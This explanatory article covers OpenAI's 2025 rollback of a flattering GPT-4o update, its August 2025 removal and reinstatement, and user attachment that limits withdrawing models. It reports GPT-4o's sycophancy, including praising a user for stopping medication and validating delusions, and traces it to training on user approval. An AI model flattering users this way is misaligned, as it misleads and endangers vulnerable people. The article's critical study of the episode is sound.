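# The removal and return of GPT-4o in 2025: user dependence and the practical limits on withdrawing an AI model

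## How ChatGPT offers its models and what it means to withdraw one

GPT-4o is a language model that the American company OpenAI released in May 2024, and it was the default model in ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, for more than a year. OpenAI withdrew it three times, each in a different sense. In April 2025 it rolled back an update that had made the model flatter users, within four days of releasing it. In August 2025 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5, the model's successor, then restored it for paying users within days of an outcry. In February 2026 it retired the model from ChatGPT and did not reverse the decision, although *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) found that posts under the protest hashtag #keep4o peaked around that date. These events raise the question of how far users' dependence on a model, apart from any contract, limits a developer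 that wants or needs to withdraw it.

### How a person comes to be served by a model

Anyone can use ChatGPT for free, within limits. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* lists the paid plans available in August 2025: Plus at $20 a month, Team at $30, Pro at $200, and Enterprise and Edu for companies and universities. A user's plan determines how much control they have over which model answers.

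A user who doesn't choose a model gets the default. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and acknowledged that one default could not suit them all. Free users also had a cap on their use of GPT-4o. When they reached it, ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model, which from May 2025 was GPT-4.1 mini.

Paying users could choose a model themselves from a menu called the model picker. By the summer of 2025, the menu had grown long. It listed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI recommended for coding, and "reasoning" models such as o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the menu a "very confusing mess", as Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*.

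GPT-5 was meant to simplify the choice of model. It consists of several models and a router, a component that picks which of them answers a given message. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router chooses based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed and any explicit request in the message (such as "think hard about this"). OpenAI keeps training it on signals that include when users switch models. On launch day, the company told customers in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that they no longer needed to choose the "right" model for a task.

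Some older models remained available as legacy models, which users could add back to the model picker by switching on a setting. Pro, Team and Enterprise customers were to have this setting from the start, Plus subscribers got it only after the complaints, and free users never got it, according to BGR's *How To Use GPT-4o In ChatGPT If You Hate The GPT-5 Upgrade*. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that in company and university workspaces, an administrator has to enable legacy models before anyone there can pick one. People who used ChatGPT without logging in may also have kept GPT-4o after the launch. BGR's *Don't Like ChatGPT 5?* reports that they did, and OpenAI's own notes make GPT-5 the default only for "logged-in users". The removal in August 2025 was therefore partial, though it affected free and Plus accounts, which most people use.

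In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected" (quoted in Wu). Under this policy, a subscriber could start a conversation with GPT-4o and get a reply from a different model when the subject became painful.

All of this concerns the ChatGPT app. Developers reach the same family of models through the API, an interface that lets their own software call OpenAI's models. The developer names a model in every request and pays by the token, a fragment of a word. OpenAI's *GPT-4o*, the model's page for developers, lists a price of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Changes OpenAI makes to a model in the app need not affect the API. In August 2025, after ChatGPT's users had lost GPT-4o, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that it was still available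 through the API, with no announced plan to end it.

### GPT-4o's time in service, and its several versions

The "o" in GPT-4o stands for "omni", and the model accepts images as well as text. Wu, an independent researcher, calculated from OpenAI's release records that it was the default for 451 days, from its release on 13 May 2024 until 7 August 2025, and left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 641 days after release. The 641 days include those in August 2025 when most users could not reach the model. Leaving aside the original ChatGPT model, no other model had been the default for as long when Wu wrote. Wu also cites estimates by Appfigures, which tracks app sales, that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day GPT-4o was announced.

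For the people who fought to keep GPT-4o, it differed from other models mostly in its manner. In announcing the retirement, OpenAI (2026) mentioned paying users who preferred its "conversational style and warmth". One user whom Fortune (2026) quoted said that every model can say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". Wu collected 61,846 posts under the #keep4o hashtag and found 22,879 that gave an explicit reason for keeping the model or opposing its removal. The reason was its style or the quality of its replies (naturalness, a grasp of context, empathy) in 30.6% of these posts, and trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship in 36.7%; a post could count in two categories. Because these posts come from campaigners, they are poor evidence about the much larger number of people who used GPT-4o because they had never changed the default model.

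Which GPT-4o the campaigners meant is harder to say than it looks, because OpenAI kept changing the model under an unchanged name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record the changes with varying candour. For August 2024 the entry says that users tended to prefer the new version and admits that OpenAI could not say exactly how its answers differed. The November 2024 update made its writing more natural. In January 2025 the model got more recent knowledge and became "a bit more enthusiastic" with emoji; in March it became more concise and used fewer of them. Then came the April update that OpenAI reversed. By early May 2025 the company counted five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launch, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ("Sycophancy" is the field's word for a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense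 of accuracy or their interests.)

Developers can guard against this in a way that ChatGPT's users cannot. OpenAI's API offers snapshots, which are dated versions that do not change, and aliases, which are names that point to whichever version OpenAI currently assigns to them. GPT-4o has three snapshots, from May, August and November 2024. The name "gpt-4o" is an alias, and a user in the developer forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?* recalled that OpenAI had moved it forward from the May snapshot about a month after a newer one came out. Developers who want stable behaviour therefore request a snapshot by its date.

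The version in ChatGPT was called chatgpt-4o-latest in the API, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* describes it as the GPT-4o model used in ChatGPT. This name was also an alias. In March 2025 OpenAI said that it planned to bring that month's improvements to a dated snapshot within weeks. By Wu's account it never did, and the newest fixed version is still the one from November 2024. The GPT-4o that people were talking to in the summer of 2025, and that they wanted back, was therefore available outside ChatGPT only through the alias, which OpenAI switched off on 17 February 2026, four days after the model left the app. After that, anyone who heard that GPT-4o was "still in the API" and looked there for the model they knew would have found an older version.

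### Four acts that go by one name

Saying that OpenAI "withdrew" GPT-4o can mean any of four things, which place quite different burdens on the user and the developer.

The mildest form of withdrawal is a rollback, in which the developer replaces an update with the previous version. The model keeps its name and its place in the menu. The full rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 took about 24 hours, which OpenAI attributed to the need to keep the service stable. OpenAI also rolled back o4-mini in June 2025, less than a week after an update, because its automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. A rollback requires an earlier version that is still fit to serve, and the sooner it happens, the fewer people have grown used to the new one.

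Changing the default model affects far more people than withdrawing one, because everyone who never chose a model gets a different one. Users who prefer the old model can still go back to it if it stays in the picker. The two changes are easy to confuse because on 7 August 2025 OpenAI changed the default and, for free and Plus users, removed the old model at the same time.

Retiring a model ends access to it within a product. When GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026, users kept their old conversations, but a newer model continued them. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that ChatGPT's voice mode and image generator kept working because they run on related but separate models. Access through the API did not change that day.

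In the last stage, which OpenAI's API pages call a shutdown, all access ends and the model no longer accepts requests. However, OpenAI tells developers that some of them may be able to keep a model running past its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity.

OpenAI uses the word "deprecated" inconsistently, which makes these harder to tell apart. In *Deprecations*, its list of API retirements, a "deprecated" model is one that still works but whose end OpenAI has announced. Yet OpenAI's January 2026 post on GPT-4o says the company "first deprecated" the model in August 2025, when it had in fact removed it overnight. The press has also confused them. When OpenAI announced in November 2025 that it would end the chatgpt-4o-latest alias, VentureBeat ran the story under the headline *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. The three dated snapshots remained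 available for months after that.

Put in order, OpenAI's dates for the end of the text model stretch over seventeen months:

| Date | What ended, or is due to end | Where GPT-4o remained |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Its place as the default, and access on free and Plus accounts (Plus regained it within days) | Legacy setting on higher plans; the API |
| 13 February 2026 | Ordinary use in ChatGPT on every plan | Custom GPTs (tailored chatbots) of business and university customers; the API |
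| 17 February 2026 | The alias for the ChatGPT version | The same Custom GPTs; three API snapshots |
| 3 April 2026 | Custom GPTs | Three API snapshots |
| 23 October 2026 | The May 2024 snapshot | Two API snapshots |
| 14 January 2027 | The August and November 2024 snapshots | Nowhere on the standard API |

### Why it matters whether a model can be pulled

Much of the thinking about dangerous AI relies on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take a specific measure if a specific danger sign appears. For example, a developer might promise to restrict a model if tests show that it can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, and to keep the restriction until the model has safeguards that work. If the sign appears before release, keeping the promise means delaying the release. But tests can miss danger signs, and OpenAI itself concluded from the April episode that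 its evaluations "won't catch everything". If the sign appears when millions of people already use the model, the promise assumes that the developer can withdraw what it has released.

OpenAI could technically withdraw GPT-4o because the model ran on computers under the company's control. It could not do the same with the two open-weight models it released two days before GPT-5, because outsiders can run those on their own machines and nobody can recall the copies. Obligations or pressure might still keep a developer from withdrawing a model it controls.

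The contractual limits on withdrawing a model are notice periods and the service terms that set out what a provider owes its customers. For the API, OpenAI publishes minimum notice periods of six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, while preview models may get as little as two weeks. These periods are not strictly binding. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would withdraw the last GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027, three months later, although the policy appears to require six. A developer opened a thread on OpenAI's forum to complain of a shutdown "without required notice". More importantly, the policy allows shorter notice where "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", which covers the situation that if-then commitments are meant to address.

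The notice OpenAI gives ChatGPT users before retiring a model has varied. It gave none before removing GPT-4o in August 2025 and 15 days before retiring it in early 2026. Later in 2026, it gave 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3.

Practical limits on withdrawing a model are pressures that come from users, revenue, reputation or concern for people's welfare, rather than from contracts or law. When OpenAI explained why it had brought GPT-4o back in August 2025, it cited feedback from some Plus and Pro users and mentioned no duty to anyone. These users had said that they needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation" to another model and that they liked the way GPT-4o talked. Needing more time is a case of instrumental dependence, where people have built work or routines around how a particular model behaves. Liking how a model talks can develop into relational attachment, an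 emotional bond with a model that the user treats as a friend, a partner or a source of support. People in either position can cancel a subscription or protest loudly, and some may be harmed if the model is withdrawn suddenly. A developer has to consider these risks even when it has the legal right to withdraw the model.

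## The April 2025 rollback of a flattering update

The first of the three withdrawals was the easiest. On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a new one, and finished the next day. The company issued no changelog. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), OpenAI said only that the update changed how the model saved memories, made it better at science and mathematics, and made it guide conversations more actively. Altman announced that its "intelligence and personality" had improved. He also conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for praising excessively, and promised a fix.

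Users spent the weekend posting examples of the praise, as Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune. OpenAI watched the feedback for two days and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began the full rollback. Altman posted the next day that free users had the old version back and that paying users would probably get it later that day (Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025). The old version was running for everyone by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

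The edited prompt reduced the flattery but could not remove its source. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued at the time that once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is stored in its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and new instructions cannot remove it. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, said in a Reddit question session that system prompts are too imprecise to teach a model something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully. Returning to the earlier version removed the altered weights.

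OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, a short post on 29 April, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison called that post "relatively thin", but he welcomed the second, published on 2 May, and compared it to a good engineering report on a service outage. The second post is still the main source for what went wrong.

### The replies that caused alarm

One user told ChatGPT that, in a variant of the trolley problem, they had saved a toaster from a runaway trolley at the expense of some cows and cats. The model answered that this was "not 'wrong'", just "revealing", CNN (2025) reported. Another user pitched a joke business selling "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it, according to VentureBeat (2025).

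The reply that worried people most went to a user who said they had stopped taking their medication. ChatGPT told them, "I am so proud of you," and said it honoured their journey. Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* reports that OpenAI declined to comment on the case when the BBC asked.

Users picked out these screenshots because they were absurd or shocking, and some users had set out to get such responses. Mint's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes people "baiting the bot" into ridiculous answers. VentureBeat mentions a user who pretended to have paranoid delusions and got praise for them. So we can't tell from these examples how often the model behaved like this with someone who meant what they wrote. OpenAI didn't dispute the general picture, though. In its second post,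 it said the update had gone beyond flattery, and the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### How training produced the flattery

OpenAI updates GPT-4o by starting with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text and training it on examples of good answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, OpenAI's system scores the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, which may track whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model.

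The weights given to different reward signals can change which answer training favours. In a made-up example, a user asks about a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on a signal for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the frank answer. If the approval signal is added with weight *w*, the totals become 0.8 + 0.4*w* and 0.5 + 0.9*w*, so training favours the flattering answer if *w* exceeds 0.6.

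OpenAI's explanation is similar, although the company did not disclose how it weighted its reward signals or what its "primary reward signal" measured. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that an answer went wrong, but users also tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes in the update, weakened the primary signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A thumbs-up also records only how someone felt about an answer when they read it, and someone who enjoys hearing that their plan is brilliant may regret the plan a year later.

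The other changes included fresher data and adjustments to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it on its own, and the company suspected that combining them caused the problem. It had seen cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so generally. A system message may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said that the update had launched with one that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and neither post describes retraining the model without the thumbs data to see whether the flattery went away.

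Later reporting suggests that the problem started before this update. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a Wall Street Journal article on how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. People who worked on the model told the newspaper that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization", and some had warned that relying on it too heavily could make the model unsafe. These sources are anonymous, but their account fits Altman's public complaint about "the last couple of" updates. If they are right, OpenAI's training was already pushing GPT-4o to please users, and the thumbs data added to that.

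### Why testing missed it

OpenAI checked its updates in several ways before releasing them. In offline evaluations, it tested the model on fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mainly covered harm that a malicious user might do. In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Experienced staff also talked to the model to see how it came across, which the company called a "vibe check".

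The update did well in offline evaluations and A/B tests. But none of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, told the models to avoid it. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The A/B tests were a poor substitute because they measured whether users were pleased, which was roughly what the thumbs data had trained the model to achieve.

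Accounts of the vibe check differ. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off and others were more concerned about its change of tone and style, but that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times, describe a clearer warning. They report that the Model Behavior team found the version that won the A/B test, known internally as HH, too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy.

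Both accounts can be true if that discussion took place outside the formal testing. But it matters which is closer to what the people deciding on the launch had heard. Managers might be excused for setting aside a vague unease when every number looked good, but less so if the team responsible for the model's tone had told them what was wrong. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and that this was the wrong call.

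Georgetown Law's brief, written by former federal technology officials, adds that OpenAI had lost many of its safety researchers over the previous year and, according to the Financial Times, had cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. These changes probably explain less than they seem to, because running the same tests for longer would not have revealed flattery, which none of them measured, and the people who did notice a problem did so before the launch.

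### What the usage figures showed

In the A/B test, users who got HH were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's posts leave out this result. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the team in charge of the product. The Wall Street Journal's sources describe a similar effect from training GPT-4o on user signals in general, rather than from the April update specifically. One person who worked on the model said that the effect on daily users was "not a small, statistically significant bump, but like a 'wow' bump".

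Two newspapers, each relying on people inside the company, reported that training on users' approval brought people back more often. Neither published a number or a document, and the finding about HH comes from a test on a small group before the full release. OpenAI's second post lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure but doesn't report them for this update. A company spokesperson told the Times that OpenAI pays attention to whether users return because it shows that they find ChatGPT useful. Better evidence may come from OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, which a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

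If the employees are right, OpenAI withdrew a version that was doing well on a measure the company cared about. The company faced commercial pressure to keep it, but the embarrassment of doing so evidently outweighed that pressure.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

In its second post, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality, deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the metrics looked good. It said it would consider an opt-in "alpha" phase in which users could try some updates before release. It would also give spot checks by staff more weight in the final decision, add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Its earlier post, on 29 April, had promised to let users choose among several default personalities.

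The last of these is the easiest to verify, since by November 2025 customers could pick personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". There is evidence that later models flatter less. OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Outside researchers have also found improvements. A team from City University of New York and King's College London judged GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce beliefs that might be delusional.

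In July 2025 Georgetown Law concluded that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the company had carried out its corrective actions, because it had published no technical details of them and had arranged no independent verification. Better results from later models don't show that OpenAI kept its promises about procedure, since improved training could account for them even if the company never ran an alpha phase or delayed a launch over a tester's doubts. The o4-mini update that OpenAI rolled back in June 2025 also suggests that the company's checks before release still had gaps.

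OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not carry too much weight. But in a December 2025 memo to staff, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" so that ChatGPT would reach the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two answers. The Journal reported that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of the method, and a spokeswoman said that OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Even if so, OpenAI was returning to the kind of data that had caused the trouble in April, for the same reason it had used it before.

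### Why the rollback met little resistance

Many of the people affected by this withdrawal had asked for it. In a post that Engadget reproduced, one user demanded to know when OpenAI would be "pulling the plug on the new GPT-4o". Jang said that some users appreciated the outgoing, emoji-filled personality, particularly for brainstorming and design. But they had known it for less than a week, hardly long enough for instrumental dependence or relational attachment to develop. OpenAI could also replace the update with the version the same users had been using until a few days earlier. In this case, concern for its reputation gave the company a reason to act quickly.

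It also helped that the fault was obvious. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was "really, really bad" at it. A model that flattered more skilfully would have drawn fewer complaints, and its users might have wanted to keep it.

The version that OpenAI restored came close to being such a model. It dated from late March and was called GG internally, and Altman's complaint about the last couple of updates applied to it too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but the Wall Street Journal later judged that it "remained sycophantic". The public evidence does not show how much milder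 GG was than HH. Families later blamed GPT-4o for deaths and delusions, in some cases over conversations that began before the April update or continued after it. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default until August, which gave users three more months to get used to the way it talked.

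## The August 2025 removal and reinstatement

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in a livestream on the morning of Thursday 7 August 2025. Partway through, a presenter said that the company would be "deprecating all of our previous models" and wanted to give them a proper goodbye. She asked GPT-5 and GPT-4o, which was one of the models being retired, to each write a eulogy for the old models. She read out a line from GPT-4o's eulogy and called it generic, then said GPT-5's had more rhythm and felt more personal. In Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*, a machine transcript of the stream, she adds that using GPT-5 feels like chatting with a "high IQ and EQ friend". By the end of the day, people on Reddit were mourning GPT-4o as a lost friend.

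### What OpenAI removed, and from whom

*The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes the release notes OpenAI published the same day, which listed the models to be retired: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.5, o3, o3-pro, o4-mini and o4-mini-high. Users kept their old conversations, but ChatGPT now continued each one with the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Chats begun with GPT-4o reopened in GPT-5, and those begun with o3 reopened in GPT-5 Thinking, the new reasoning model.

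Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts began to receive GPT-5 that day, while Enterprise and Edu accounts were due to get it a week later. Each account lost the old models when it got GPT-5, although Pro and Team customers, unlike Plus subscribers, could still use them through the legacy setting. Because the rollout was slower than OpenAI had planned, some people kept GPT-4o slightly longer than others.

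Users on free and Plus accounts had no time to prepare. The press learned of the removal at the launch, and Tangermann's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5, Says It's Shutting Down All Previous Models* reported it on the day it took effect. Companies had about a week before their own switch, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch*. Anthropic, by contrast, announced in May that it would retire three Claude 3 models and shut off access two months later, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. (Platformer's writer discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.) Even with this notice, about 200 people held a mock funeral for Claude 3 in a San Francisco warehouse on 2 August, five days before GPT-5 came out.

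OpenAI kept the older models available through its API, although TechRadar warned businesses that they would not stay there for long. Willison expected a small number of determined ChatGPT users to switch to other companies' chat apps that used GPT-4o through the API.

### Why OpenAI wanted one system instead of a menu

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave the main reason at the launch. Users previously had to choose between quick answers from ordinary models and slower, more careful ones from reasoning models, he said, and GPT-5 "eliminates this choice" (AIwire, 2025). The router would adjust the amount of reasoning to suit each question.

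There is good evidence that the old menu served most people badly. On Sunday 10 August, Altman disclosed the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. Since the launch, that share had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The earlier Plus figure is the more striking, because those subscribers were paying for access to reasoning models and could have picked one at any time. Many were presumably still using GPT-4o because it was ChatGPT's default. The figures show that far more people were now getting answers from a reasoning model, but not whether they found those answers better.

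A router can also save money by sending easy questions to a cheaper model. OpenAI's launch post did not mention this, but some users suspected it at once. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies routing, told Goldman that the method had economic as well as technical advantages. OpenAI was short of computing power. A week after the launch, Altman said the company was "out of GPUs", the chips that run its models.

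None of this required OpenAI to remove the old models. It could have made GPT-5 the default, let the router choose a model for everyone who never opened the menu, and kept GPT-4o for those who wanted it, though it would have needed the chips to run both. Within a week, it had adopted roughly that arrangement for paying customers.

OpenAI had also set out to change how ChatGPT talked, and described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o and lighter on emoji. The share of sycophantic replies to prompts written to provoke flattery had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. In its launch post, OpenAI acknowledged that cutting sycophancy can make users less satisfied, but said GPT-5's other improvements would keep conversations good. Users who wanted a different manner could choose from four personalities called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd.

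OpenAI already knew that some people relied on GPT-4o emotionally. In a post the week before the launch, it had admitted that the model sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency", and had promised more careful answers to questions such as whether to leave a partner. Willison relayed a comment on that post by Casey Fiesler, a professor who discusses technology ethics on TikTok. She thought ChatGPT should be more careful, but said that people who already relied on it for such advice could experience the sudden change as a loss. In its launch post, OpenAI treated GPT-4o as a model that GPT-5 had made redundant, and it did not present the removal as a safety measure.

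### The fault on launch day

GPT-5 made a poor first impression partly because its router failed. The router, which Altman called the "autoswitcher", moves questions from the fast model to the reasoning model. On Friday 8 August, Altman wrote that it had been out of action for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. A user who asked a difficult question during those hours may have got a quick answer from the weaker model, with nothing on the screen to show which model had produced it. Altman said that GPT-5 would seem smarter from that Friday on, and that OpenAI was also adjusting the "decision boundary", the level of difficulty at which the router sends a question to the reasoning model.

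Meanwhile, people were posting GPT-5's mistakes, and VentureBeat collected several, including a wrong answer to 5.9 = *x* + 5.11 and a mistaken claim about whether 8.888… equals 9. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell which errors came from the broken router and which GPT-5 would have made anyway. Some of the disappointment was unrelated to the router. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Goldman that each earlier numbered model had been a massive jump and that GPT-5 was "not noticeably better".

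The router failure therefore makes it hard to tell how much of the backlash was about losing GPT-4o. For about a day, people were comparing a model they knew well with a partly broken successor, and some of them would have been content with a working GPT-5. But the failure does not explain complaints about coldness or missing personality, which continued after OpenAI had fixed the router.

### The outcry

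Complaints filled Reddit's ChatGPT forum almost as soon as GPT-5 launched. One post, which Platformer says drew 10,000 upvotes, accused OpenAI of "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history". Its writer said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. A week later, Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called the episode the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history.

The removal disrupted some users' workflows. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) reproduces a complaint, first reported by The Verge, from a Plus subscriber who had used GPT-4o for creative ideas, o3 for logic, o3-pro for research and GPT-4.5 for writing. "What kind of corporation deletes a workflow of 8 models overnight", the subscriber asked, adding that they had cancelled. The router was a step backwards for a user like that, who had already learned which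 model suited which job. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who had tested GPT-5 before its release, was also dismayed that OpenAI had switched his models without asking.

Others described something closer to bereavement. One Redditor said that GPT-4o had been like a best friend and that losing it felt as if someone had died. On a forum for people in romantic relationships with AI, a user called GPT-4o their partner and was afraid to talk to GPT-5 "because it feels like cheating". The reaction extended beyond English speakers. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* quotes a user of the Chinese app Xiaohongshu who said that other people get tired and have lives of their own, and that only GPT-4o could respond at any moment. Another person missed GPT-4.5, writing that it had been their "only friend" and that its replacement answered them in a single sentence.

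Many complaints don't fit neatly under either work or attachment. Willison quoted a commenter who used GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and who found that the change affected their ability to work. For this person, the model's warmth was part of what made it useful. The examples journalists chose in the first days cannot show how common each motive was, but researchers who later analysed the protesters' posts could measure this.

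On Friday Altman and several colleagues held a question session about GPT-5 on Reddit, which requests for GPT-4o dominated. One user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman called this an evocative image and said OpenAI was working on something. When asked to keep both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, he said the company was "looking into this now", according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. Users also organised appeals, including a Reddit post that urged anyone who missed GPT-4o to contact OpenAI.

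Several people in the session said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Ticong's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (2025) gives no number, and neither OpenAI nor any news outlet appears to have published one. Only a very large number of cancellations would have hurt the company directly. A Plus subscription brings in $240 a year, and OpenAI expected its annualised revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). More than 800,000 Plus subscribers would have to cancel to reduce that revenue by 1%.

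The following week, however, Altman said that ChatGPT was reaching a new high in users every day and that API traffic had doubled within 48 hours of the launch. Most daily users pay nothing, and most API customers are software developers, so neither figure shows how many Plus subscribers left, or how many would have left if OpenAI had not brought GPT-4o back.

### How the reversal unfolded

Altman gave way about a day after the launch. Shortly before noon in California on Friday 8 August, he wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus users and would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". A post on X soon afterwards, reproduced in Willison (2025), repeated the promise among other news about the rollout. OODA Loop, summarising an interview in The Verge, reports that Altman made the decision himself.

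OpenAI kept the promise over the weekend by adding a "show legacy models" setting that let Plus subscribers select GPT-4o again. Altman conceded in a post that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's traits mattered to people, though he still thought GPT-5 was better in most ways. On Sunday, when he posted the figures on reasoning models, he also offered much higher limits on their use.

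On Tuesday 12 August, Altman announced that GPT-4o was "back in the model picker for all paid users by default". The wording misled some readers. GPT-5 was still the default model; "by default" meant that paying customers would see GPT-4o in the menu without changing a setting. A separate setting, "Show additional models", added o3, GPT-4.1 and a small version of GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-4.5 came back only for subscribers to the $200 Pro plan because, Altman wrote, "it costs a lot of GPUs". A Plus subscriber who had relied on GPT-4.5 for companionship would have had to pay ten times as much to use it again.

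Press accounts differ on how long the reversal took because they date it from different steps. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) reported Friday's promise on the day Altman made it. Platformer put the reversal on Sunday, when the setting was live and Altman was announcing further concessions. SiliconANGLE dated the model's return to Tuesday's post. OpenAI took one day to promise GPT-4o's return, two or three to restore it for Plus subscribers through a setting, and five to put it back in every paying customer's menu.

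The reinstatement excluded free users, who made up most of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users, so for most people who had used GPT-4o, the removal of 7 August was permanent. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* objected that the model now required a $20 monthly fee, which left "a lot of vulnerable users in the lurch".

OpenAI set no end date for paying users' access to GPT-4o. On Friday, Altman had said the company was watching usage to decide how long to keep the model, but he didn't say how much use would be enough. By Tuesday his language was softer: "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." That was OpenAI's first commitment to ChatGPT users about GPT-4o's removal, but it didn't specify how much notice they would get. Even John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball and found the attachment to GPT-4o baffling, thought it was reasonable for paying customers to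 expect some warning, though unreasonable to expect old models to stay forever.

### What else OpenAI conceded

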